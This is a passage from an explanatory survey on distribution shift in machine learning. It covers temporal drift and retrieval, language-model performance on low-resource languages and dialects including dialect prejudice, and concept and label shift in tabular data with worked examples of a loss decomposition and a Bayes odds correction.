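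Giving recent text more weight may help. Thomas and colleagues compared pretraining on the last five years of web text with pretraining on all available years. Models trained only on the recent text usually predicted the next year's web pages and biomedical abstracts better, but showed no clear advantage on arXiv papers.

When a task's correct answers have changed, recent labelled examples are the most direct way to teach a model the new ones. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to identify the type of weakness behind reported software vulnerabilities. When trained only on examples from the latest year, the model was on average 2.6 points more accurate on the following year's vulnerabilities than when trained on the same number of examples sampled from all earlier years.

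### Retrieval and web search

Developers can address both new words and changed facts without updating the model by giving it current documents along with the question. Lazaridou and colleagues tested two models on questions about articles from 2009, one trained on news up to the end of 2008 and the other up to the end of 2009. Both models received the article and scored 0.47 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. But when models had to answer from memory who held particular government offices in 2019, they were much less accurate the earlier their pretraining text ended.

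Context helps with unfamiliar words in the same way. The older model's perplexity on a new word was about 695 at its first mention in a document. It fell to 76 at the second mention when the first was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word.

These experiments supplied the right document, and the answer was a passage in it. A search engine may return an old page, and a model may prefer the outdated answer from its training data. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) argues that retrieval, like fine-tuning and direct editing of a model's stored facts, has mostly focused on correcting isolated facts. But a change of government, for example, alters many connected facts at once. When a task changes, retrieval can help if the new rule is written down, as in a medical guideline or a software library's documentation. It helps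 less with unwritten conventions, such as the category researchers now choose for a paper on neural network attacks.

### Telling the model the date

Stating the current date in the prompt helps only with facts that have changed, and only if the training data contain the new fact. A model trained on text about several prime ministers can then choose the right one for the date. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites work by Dhingra and colleagues (2022) that builds dates into the model, so users can ask for a fact as of a particular time. For facts from after the cutoff, the date can only indicate that an answer may be out of date and that a search is needed.

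Models that are not told the current date may misjudge it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) cites a case in which Google's Nano Banana model, asked about events in December 2024, replied that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. Knowing the date also helps less if a model misjudges where its own knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* found that models can misreport their cutoffs, and that smaller models are less likely to decline questions about later events and so more likely to invent an answer.

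## Dialects and low-resource languages in large language models

Text in languages such as Ewe and Oromo is scarce in pretraining data because people have put little of it online. The best language models now answer translated exam questions almost as well in Swahili as in English, but they do worse on facts that people have recorded mainly in a local language, and most of them translate badly to and from the smallest languages. A dialect is often close to a standard language that the pretraining data cover well, but models still make more mistakes on the dialect than on the standard language, and some associate its speakers with worse character traits.

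### What makes a language low-resource

A language is low-resource for a model if the pretraining data contain little usable text in it. Estimates of a language's share of the web depend on which sites or pages they count. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates shares of web pages instead, with English at 20.1%, Chinese at 19.0% and Hindi at 3.8%. Among the most visited sites, its figure for Chinese falls to 2.8%.

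Developers take much of their pretraining data from the Common Crawl archive. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each made up less than 0.1% of the pages in an August 2026 crawl. The 1.7 billion figure is rough because Keenable gives speaker numbers for only seven of the 122. The page counts depend on software that identifies each page's main language, and such software tends to make more mistakes on rare languages.

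Filtering further reduces the share of dialects and low-resource languages in pretraining data. Filters meant to remove low-quality pages can misclassify unfamiliar writing as low-quality if they are built around standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. The usual English-only filter on image–text data is meant to exclude other languages altogether. The remaining pages in a low-resource language may include machine translations of English pages, from which a model learns the translation software's mistakes and little about the places where people speak the language.

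Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into the tokens a model reads, add another disadvantage. Developers usually build a tokenizer's list of tokens by repeatedly merging the characters or bytes that occur together most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while words in rarer languages stay in pieces. In the worst case, the sample contains hardly any text in a script, and the tokenizer has to spell out each letter in bytes. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and an Amharic letter three, so a five-letter Amharic word could need 15 tokens. Users who pay by the token then pay more for the same message, less text fits into the model's context, and the model has to assemble each word from fragments. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) names tokenization as one possible reason models do better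 in some languages than in others, but doesn't isolate its effect.

### Translated exam questions

The easiest way to compare a model's performance across languages is to translate a test. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. The last four columns of the table come from Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, which gives Claude models' Global-MMLU scores as a percentage of each model's English score. The first two columns show the same percentage for two models from late 2024, calculated from the raw scores in an older version of the page, *Multilingual Support*.

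| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 96.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 89.3% | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 85.9% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 83.9% | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 64.9% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

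Earlier models did worse. OpenAI reported in its GPT-4o system card that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic on one translated test. The Amharic score is lower than guessing would normally give on a multiple-choice test, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

The first two columns are not strictly comparable with the others. The 2024 models answered a different translation of MMLU, which professional translators made for OpenAI, and the current models used the highest reasoning setting, which many users don't. But some of the progress doesn't depend on the change of test. On the professional translation, five later Claude models had Yoruba scores between 52.7% and 80.3% of their English scores, according to another older copy of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*.

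Reporting scores as a percentage of the English score also makes the remaining gap look small. If a model scores 93% in English and 96.3% of that in Yoruba, its Yoruba score is 89.6%, so its error rate is about 50% higher in Yoruba (10.4% versus 7%). The current page covers only 14 languages besides English, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cautions that output quality varies by language.

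Translated tests show how well a model reads a language, but they reveal little about what it knows of the places where people speak it. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that the ranking of models depends on whether the test includes them. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, excludes questions that GPT-4o flagged as culturally sensitive, because its English source datasets contain many Western, particularly American, assumptions. This makes the comparison between languages fairer but doesn't add any local content. A model tested in Yoruba may have seen the English question and its answer in pretraining, and then it needs only enough Yoruba to recognize the question.

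Translation errors have the opposite effect, since they can make a question unanswerable in only one language. These errors can't matter much for the best model, Fable 5.2, because errors and weak Yoruba together lower its score by just 1.5% relative to English.

Another way to separate reading from knowledge is to give the model the text that contains the answer. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) did this with 559 English articles in up to 18 languages. After allowing for the loss already present in Portuguese, the average gap was 0.016, which is small if the score runs from 0 to 1, as such scores usually do. This suggests that models can use information they are given in many languages, and that much of the trouble lies in their knowledge or their writing.

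### Exams written in the language

Romanou and colleagues built INCLUDE-2.0 from real exams instead of translating English ones. It contains more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African, from school, university, professional certification and licensing exams, including driving tests. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English so they could ask each model the same question in both languages.

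GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they need. Region-agnostic questions, such as those on algebra, have the same answer everywhere. Region-conditional questions, such as those on the legal voting age, have answers that depend on the country, so a model that has learned another country's rule will get them wrong. Region-anchored questions, such as those on major historical events, cover facts also found in English reference works, while region-embedded questions, such as those on traditional instruments, cover facts found mainly in local sources. Two people labelled a sample of 100 questions and agreed with GPT-5.5 about 80% of the time on average.

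The table gives accuracy averaged over languages for the first and last of these types.

| Model | Region-agnostic, original | Region-agnostic, English | Region-embedded, original | Region-embedded, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9% | 72.1% | 57.0% | 51.0% |
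| Qwen 3-32B | 64.3% | 71.6% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.7% | 66.8% | 45.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 29.5% | 35.4% |

The three commercial models did better in the original language than in English, which suggests that language is no longer their main obstacle on average. Most open-weight models did better in English. But the English scores are an imperfect measure of what a model could do without a language barrier. People did not fully check the translations, and about one question in eight is about language and linguistics. A question about Twi grammar, for example, may make little sense in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash also did 5.6 points better in the original language on region-agnostic questions, which local knowledge can't explain. Some of the commercial models' advantage in the original language therefore probably comes from what the translations lost.

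Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the open-weight models' difficulty concerns regional facts in particular. Of the questions a model answers correctly in English, let D be the share it gets wrong in the original language. The part specific to regional knowledge is then

Δ = D_regional − D_agnostic,

because region-agnostic questions demand the same reading but no local facts. D_regional ranged from 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 57.5% for Llama 3.1-8B, but Δ was never more than 5.8 points. When a model knows a regional fact in English but fails to produce it in the local language, the cause is mostly general weakness in that language.

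Other facts seem to be missing in both languages. All the models did worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, by 14.5 points on average for the four commercial models. On 13.6% of the questions of these two types, the 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language. The share was 34.2% for Ghana, 30.0% for Nigeria and 25.3% for Ethiopia. Romanou and colleagues interpret these as facts that current models lack, but some of the questions may be faulty. On almost half of the Ghanaian questions in this group, the models did significantly worse than guessing. Models that simply lack a fact should do about as well as guessing, so consistently wrong answers point to a shared misconception or an error in the answer key.

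Accuracy also varied widely between languages. The best model for each language scored 94.8% in Turkish, 90.5% in Nepali and 83.5% in Telugu, but 46.3% in Ga, 45.1% in Ewe and 27.0% in Oromo. Guessing would score 25%. Romanou and colleagues warn against ranking languages by these scores, because each country's exams differ in subject and difficulty. Galician, for example, is close to Portuguese and Spanish, yet its best score was 31.7%, so the fault probably lies in the questions. The Oromo result is harder to interpret, because the best score came from a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, so much stronger commercial models did little or no better than guessing.

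Text-generation tests support the view that the smallest languages lag badly. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has models translate texts through sequences of languages and back, then scores the quality of the result. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones. The next-best model on the latter, Qwen3.5-397B, scored only 43.7. Errors add up along a sequence, so these scores overstate the loss from a single translation, but the gap between the two models shows that performance on these languages depends heavily on the model.

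In *Left Behind* (2026), models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The only model built for broad multilingual coverage did worst, and sometimes answered in a related but wrong language.

The large European and Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian, have nearly caught up with English. With the strongest models, Swahili and Yoruba have also nearly caught up on translated questions, but they lag further behind with smaller models. Many languages of Ghana, Nigeria and Ethiopia have not caught up, although the size of their gap is uncertain because their tests are the least reliable.

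### Whether larger models and more data close the gap

The open-weight models come in several sizes, so they can be used to test the effect of scale. The table shows how many points each model lost on region-agnostic questions when it answered in the original language rather than in English.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters) | 9.2 | 4.0 |
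| Qwen 3 (8 and 32 billion) | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse (8 and 32 billion) | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Apertus (8 and 70 billion) | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The gap shrank in four of the five families, yet Romanou and colleagues report no reliable evidence that scale narrows it. They fitted a regression of the form

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁ log S + β₂c + β₃c log S,

where S is the number of parameters and c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English, with further terms for differences between model families, languages and questions. A positive β₃ would mean that larger models have a smaller gap. The estimate was 0.079, with a 95% interval from −0.214 to 0.447. This leaves room for a substantial narrowing, no change or even a widening. With so few families the regression can't settle the question, and the pattern in the table is some evidence that scale helps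 a little.

Newer training seems to help at least as much as size. Gemma 4-31B is only slightly larger than Gemma 3-27B, but its gap was 1.2 points, compared with 4.0 for the older model. Qwen 3.5-27B is smaller than Qwen 3-32B, but its gap was 4.8 points, compared with 7.3 for the older model. The developers may have changed the pretraining data, the fine-tuning or the use of reasoning, and these comparisons don't show which.

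More direct evidence that training in the language matters comes from *AfroBench* (2023), which covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks and has since been extended to newer models. The gap to English was large, though smaller for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for open models. All the large language models tested did worse than models fine-tuned for the tasks. Fine-tuning needs examples for each task, so this shows that data can make up for a lack of general ability on a known task, not that the fine-tuned models know the languages better. Prompting alone does less. In *Left Behind*, prompting models to work through English helped some of them but did little for those that already reasoned in English internally.

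The training that shapes a model's manner also carries over unevenly across languages. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, Claude expresses values related to warmth most in Arabic and Hindi, and values related to rigour most in English and Russian. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer et al., 2025) reports that models' general ability and safety performance remain much weaker in many languages outside a small dominant group.

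### Dialects

Dialect tests usually give a model the same request in the standard language and in a dialect, then compare its answers. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes several of these tests. DialectBench covers 281 language varieties and ten tasks. ReDial tests reasoning with more than 1,200 pairs of prompts in Standard English and African American English, based on benchmarks of school mathematics and programming. Many models did worse on the African American English prompts. A similar study of five other English dialects found consistently worse performance across 12 datasets.

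Collecting such pairs from speakers is expensive, so researchers often generate them. Multi-VALUE, a widely used tool, rewrites Standard American English by applying grammatical rules that linguists have documented for each dialect, such as replacing "you" with "y'all". The rewrites keep the meaning, but no real speaker uses every feature at every opportunity. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested assistants that search and act on a user's email and found that requests rewritten this way lowered performance on all three of its benchmarks. As a deliberate worst case, it used the highest recorded density of dialect features. Performance fell even when the assistant had the right email, so better search alone would not remove the loss. The model that did best on standard requests was also affected most often by dialect and other variations, possibly in part because it had more accuracy to lose.

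A common scoring choice inflates the measured loss of accuracy on dialects. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found lower accuracy for Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini in every non-standard variety of English it tried. But its main results count only questions that the model had answered correctly in Standard American English, so accuracy there is 100% by construction. If a model knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will get another 10% right by luck. If any rewording makes it guess again, it will lose three-quarters of those lucky answers, and its score on the selected questions will drop by about 11 points even if the dialect causes no difficulty. A fair test should either include a control that rewords the questions within the standard language or compare accuracy on all the questions.

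Models are also poor at identifying dialects. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 struggled both to identify English dialects and to write in them. It argues that a model that can't tell Nigerian from Philippine English can't reliably understand its users. This argument is weak, since people often understand speakers whose origin they can't place. For users who want answers in their own dialect, the difficulty with writing may matter more than the difficulty with identification.

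Two remedies have shown some benefit. One is to convert dialect into the standard language before giving it to the model. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* cites work that collected over 13,000 sentence pairs from all 63 Vietnamese provinces and found that this conversion improved machine translation and sentiment analysis. The other is further training on dialect text. In *DiaLLM* (2026), continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement on benchmarks. A later stage of preference training hardly changed the scores but visibly changed how the models wrote, so a comprehension benchmark would miss much of its effect.

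### Prejudice triggered by dialect

A model can interpret a request correctly and still make biased predictions about the writer based on their dialect. Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) with the matched-guise method, which psychologists first used with recorded voices. They gave models texts with the same meaning in Standard American English and in African American English, without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to words describing the speaker.

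The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments on people. The models were also more likely to propose less prestigious jobs for speakers of the dialect, and to convict them or sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback did not remove the prejudice, and could widen the gap between the models' favourable statements about African Americans and their reaction to the dialect. This training may even add to the problem, since *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a study in which reward models, which score answers during the training, tended to prefer standard English.

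Abdullah and Orji repeated the test in 2026 on ten open-weight models, in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They used 260 statements in four varieties (Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English), and asked about the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective they computed

q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | Standard American English),

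where the score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for its length. Averaged over negative adjectives, q was 0.154 for African American English and 0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin, so such words became about 17% and 13% more likely. The models linked different words to each variety. "Shady" rose most for African American English in the neighbour scenario, and "foreign" for Nigerian Pidgin.

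The effect is real but small. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect statements with trivial preferences, such as liking red rather than blue, the changes were only modestly smaller. Nigerian Pidgin also raised the probabilities of opposite words, such as "loud" and "quiet", by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype.

In all three scenarios, Nigerian Standard English made negative adjectives less likely than Standard American English did. Abdullah and Orji still conclude that its speakers face a penalty as neighbours and roommates, because the average q over all adjectives was below zero. Their conclusion seems mistaken, since most of the decline came from negative adjectives becoming less likely, which favours the speaker.

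They also suggest that models judge less familiar varieties more harshly. The models' perplexity was 243 for African American English and 195 for Nigerian Pidgin, compared with 71 for Standard American English and 46 for Nigerian Standard English. Across the varieties, perplexity correlated at 0.92 with the average q for negative adjectives. This is consistent with the scarcity of dialect text in pretraining data, but the correlation is based on only four points. The African American English sentences also came from Twitter, so some of their perplexity may reflect informal spelling rather than dialect.

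The method requires the exact probability of each word, which several commercial developers don't release, so the repeat doesn't cover the commercial assistants that most people use. It does show that the prejudice persists in some open-weight models.

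## When the labels change: concept shift and label shift in tabular data

For most of the shifts described so far, each input has one correct answer, which a model could in principle learn from enough varied data. Under concept shift, the same input can have different correct answers in different settings. For example, a metal roof may be a sign of wealth in one country and poverty in another. The problem seems to be most common in tabular data, such as bank, hospital and census records, because a few columns leave out much of what determines the answer. Label shift also affects these records, but it is easier to correct.

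### One input with two correct answers

Suppose a model has to predict whether people have a job from records that list only their age, sex and marital status. Among married women of 40, 80% have a job in place A and 30% in place B, and each place supplies half of the cases. A rule that uses only the record has to give the same answer in both places, so it is right 55% of the time if that answer is "yes" and 45% if it is "no". Answering "yes" in A and "no" in B would be right 75% of the time, 20 points more than the better of those two, but that requires knowing the place, which isn't in the record.

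A larger training set doesn't recover them. A model trained on a billion records from both places would only learn more precisely that 55% of these women have a job. A model trained on A alone would score 30% in B, and fitting A more closely would make it more confident in the wrong answer. Records from a hundred other places wouldn't help either, since they don't show which place the next record comes from.

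Differences between places usually have a cause, though, and sometimes it is possible to record it. If c is a factor missing from the table, then

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x, c) p(c|x).

p(y|x) can differ between places even if p(y|x, c) is the same everywhere, because the mix of c differs. Suppose that in both places, 90% of women with a degree and 10% of women without one have a job. If 87.5% of the women in A have a degree and 25% in B, the employment rates are 80% and 30%. With a column for education, a single rule based on degrees is right 90% of the time in both places, which is more accurate than predicting from the place alone. Adding the column turns the concept shift into a covariate shift, so varied data can help again.

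### Dividing a loss between changed inputs and changed answers

To choose a remedy, developers need to know how much of a loss comes from each kind of change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to split it. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. R_P(x) is the model's average loss on input x when the answers follow P, and R_Q(x) is the same when they follow Q. The two can only be compared on inputs that occur in both settings, so the method defines a shared distribution S, with density

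s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only where both p(x) and q(x) are high. The increase in loss then splits into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The middle part keeps the input distribution fixed and changes how the labels depend on the inputs, so it measures concept shift. Each of the other two parts keeps that dependence fixed and changes the input distribution, one from P to S and the other from S to Q.

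For example, suppose that 80% of the people in the training data rent their homes and 20% own them, and that these shares reverse in use. The model's error rate rises from 10% to 20% for renters and from 30% to 40% for owners. The shared distribution, S, is half renters and half owners. The average error goes from 14% (P) to 20% (S with the old answers), then 30% (S with the new answers) and 36% (Q). Of this 22-point increase, 12 points come from changed inputs and 10 from changed answers.

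In practice, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which setting a row came from, and give the most weight to rows it can't classify confidently. The method needs enough labelled rows from the new setting to test a model, but not necessarily enough to train one. For inputs that occur only in the new setting, it can't detect whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, because the training data contains nothing to compare them with. It therefore attributes any drop in performance on those inputs to a change of inputs.

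Cai and colleagues tested the method on census records where they knew the cause of the shift. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, without a column for education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method attributed a substantial part of the loss to a change in how employment related to the recorded features. When they added the education column, a new model trained only on West Virginia records reached 70% in Maryland.

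They also created covariate shifts by changing the age distribution of the training data. When people up to 25 were over-represented, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, there were no older people's records to reweight, but adding some raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

The same method helps explain why DANN was one of the approaches that did not help on FMoW, the satellite benchmark. DANN trains a network to compute features that look alike in old and new images. Cai and colleagues applied the split to these features instead of the raw inputs. DANN reduced the loss from changed features, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels grew, and overall accuracy was no better than with standard training. Making features look alike across two datasets can therefore turn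 a covariate shift into a concept shift.

### How common concept shift is

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this split to US census records, taxi rides and traffic accidents. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has seven main settings. In six of them, a model learns from one state, city or year and makes predictions for another. The seventh is an artificial shift from mostly younger to mostly older Californians.

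The table shows how much accuracy the best XGBoost model lost and how much of that loss came from changed answers. XGBoost is a popular method that combines many small decision trees. The last column covers 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, and gives the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data explained by a straight-line fit to accuracy on the familiar data.

| Prediction | Shift | Points lost | Share from changed answers | Variation the line accounts for |
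|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
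| Income of $50,000 or more | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

Accuracy on the line is weak wherever changed answers dominate. In the toy model that explains the line, the shift moves and spreads the inputs but keeps the rule that connects them to labels. If that rule changes, a model that fits the old one more closely can do worse on the new data, as in place B. A larger share from changed answers doesn't always mean a weaker fit, since the taxi setting has the largest share but a better fit than the four rows below it. Changed inputs dominate in only two settings, and Liu and colleagues constructed one of them.

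They also looked at a larger set of 169 pairs of places or years in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87.2% of these pairs, changed answers accounted for over half of the loss. The paper's introduction gives 80% for what seems to be the same figure. It also gives 169 as the total number of pairs in the seven settings, so it's unclear whether the eight-point threshold excluded any. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025), a later version of the paper, extended the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changed answers were still the most common cause of the loss, and methods designed for robustness did no better than standard ones.

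Liu and colleagues argue that older tabular benchmarks hid the problem because they test shifts between demographic groups. Their measure, relative regret, compares the error of a model trained on P with that of the best possible model for Q:

relative regret = (error of the P-trained model on Q / lowest possible error on Q) − 1.

In the two-place example, a model trained on A has 70% error in B, where the best rule has 30% error, so the relative regret is 133%. On widely used datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, the regret was small when moving from the largest group defined by sex and race to the smallest.

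Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) seem to contradict this in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks from health, finance, education and public policy. Accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data correlated at 0.81. The loss in accuracy correlated at about 0.7 with the change in class rates and had no clear relation to concept shift. The four tasks with the largest changes in class rates had the largest losses, from 11.2 to 34.5 points for well-tuned tree methods.

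The two studies measure different things. Gardner and colleagues compute their correlation over all 15 tasks together, so it partly reflects that easy tasks are easy in both settings, whereas Liu and colleagues compare models within one pair of places. A change in class rates also doesn't rule out concept shift. If places A and B have the same mix of records, but people with the same record are employed at different rates, the overall rate p(y) can differ too. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they use "label shift" for any change in p(y), although the strict definition also requires p(x|y) to stay the same. TableShift therefore shows that large losses are associated with changes in class rates, but it doesn't show what caused those changes.

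Robust training methods helped little in both studies. In TableShift, they mostly narrowed the gap between accuracy on the original data and on new data by lowering accuracy on the original data. In WhyShift, tree methods did well on new data in six of the seven settings, but only because they also did better on the original data, and their drop in performance was no smaller.

### Correcting for new class rates

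When only the class rates change, the correction follows from Bayes' theorem. Let π be the share of positive cases in the training data and π′ the share in use. For any input, the odds of a positive case are

p(1|x) / p(0|x) = [p(x|1) / p(x|0)] × [π / (1 − π)].

Under label shift, the first bracket is the same in both settings. Dividing the equation for the new setting by the one for the old setting removes it and leaves

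new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose a model learned to detect a disease from data in which half of the patients had it, and it gives a new patient a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of patients now have the disease, the prior odds have fallen from 1 to 1/19. The patient's odds are then 9/19, which is a probability of about 0.32. To flag every patient who is more likely ill than not, a doctor should now require an uncorrected score above 0.95. With more than two classes, the same correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new rate to its old rate, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

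The correction needs no retraining, but the old score has to be an accurate probability. If only 80% of the patients who scored 0.9 in the original setting had the disease, the true odds were 4 to 1 and the corrected probability is about 0.17.

The correction also needs the new rate π′, which a developer can estimate without any new labels. Suppose a classifier flags a share t of true positives and a share u of negatives, both measured on labelled data from the old setting. Under label shift these shares stay the same, so the share f of all new cases that it flags is

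f = tπ′ + u(1 − π′), which gives π′ = (f − u) / (t − u).

For example, if t is 85%, u is 10% and the classifier flags 13.75% of the new patients, the new rate is 0.0375/0.75, or 5%.

This estimate becomes unreliable if the classifier barely separates the classes. With t at 55% and u at 45%, an error of one percentage point in f changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

It also fails if the cases within a class have changed. For example, a new scanner might make healthy tissue look more suspicious, so that the classifier flags 15% of healthy patients instead of 10%. If the true disease rate is 5%, the classifier now flags 18.5% of all patients, and the formula gives a disease rate of 11.3%. The correction then changes a score of 0.9 to 0.53 instead of 0.32, and the patient is wrongly flagged.

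Concept shift can make this estimate useless. If places A and B have the same mix of records, the classifier flags the same share of people in both, so the formula returns A's employment rate for B. The unlabelled records show no sign that the labels have changed.

TableShift doesn't test this correction. Gardner and colleagues assumed that developers have no information about the new setting, not even unlabelled inputs. The label-shift methods they tried, including a version of Group DRO with the classes as groups, train a model to withstand unknown changes in the class rates. These methods' poor results are therefore not evidence against adjusting the odds once the new rate is known.

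### Pretrained models for tables

Many tables hold personal records, so developers can't collect them the way they collect web text and photographs, and many developers pretrain on artificial data instead. The best-known family of models is TabPFN, whose first version was trained on millions of synthetic datasets generated by random systems of cause and effect. A user gives the model labelled rows and the rows to predict, and it returns predictions without changing its parameters. Pretraining teaches the model to infer a rule from labelled rows. If those rows come from place A, it infers A's rule, however many datasets it was pretrained on.

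Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three TableShift tasks. Under these shifts, the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The drop was largest for predicting high lead levels in children's blood, where the shift was in household poverty level, and smallest for predicting whether people vote, where the models learned from other US regions and were tested on the South. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data, with no sign of extra robustness.

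The study is small and has some inconsistencies. It reports that every model lost performance on every dataset, but also that some models improved slightly. Its comparison of models pretrained on real and synthetic tables isn't reliable, because it puts Google's TabFM in the "real" group while describing it as trained on synthetic data. It also can't show whether pretraining made the models more or less robust than older methods, because it didn't include conventional tree methods in the same test.

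The choice of measure matters too, especially for the third task, predicting whether borrowers repay a line of credit. Loza and colleagues describe this as label shift. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. It depends only on p(x|y), so pure label shift can't change it. But TableShift splits the data by a third-party estimate of the borrower's risk, which is likely to change the inputs as well. On that split, a tuned tree method lost 22.6 points of accuracy, whereas the pretrained models lost at most 0.060 in area under the curve. The models and measures differ, but this is what one would expect if much of the lost accuracy came from new class rates. In that case, adjusting the odds could recover part of the loss.

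The problem remains for subgroups in a newer version of TabPFN. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports mean and worst scores for data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, within each state and from one state to another.

| Model | Same state, mean | Same state, worst | Another state, mean | Another state, worst |
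|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 79.6 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 79.8 | 67.1 | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN, adapted | 79.2 | 71.1 | 78.5 | 68.3 |

TabPFN lost about 1.5 points on average when it moved to another state, far less than the 13-point difference between its mean and worst scores in its home state. TabPFN-3.5 had almost identical results. The adapted model, which the paper tunes for the worst case, raised the worst score by about four points in both settings. The gain was uneven, since the worst score fell by 5.4 points when the model moved from Massachusetts to Michigan. Another variant of the adaptation had a worst score of 76.9 in another state.

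Shifts also differ in how much harm they do. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies how to detect harmful shifts for TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, a similar model, on 14 datasets, and sorts the resulting accuracy losses from "catastrophic" to "benign". Like the estimate of class rates, detectors that use only the inputs can't detect a change in the answers.

### Local labels and descriptions of the setting

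A few labelled examples from the new place supply the missing information. In the two-place example, suppose a developer asks some of the women in B whether they have a job and adopts the majority answer. The developer picks the right rule 70% of the time after asking one woman, 84% after asking five and 92% after asking eleven. But a real table contains thousands of different records, so a model has to apply what it learns from one record to others, and pretraining may help with that.

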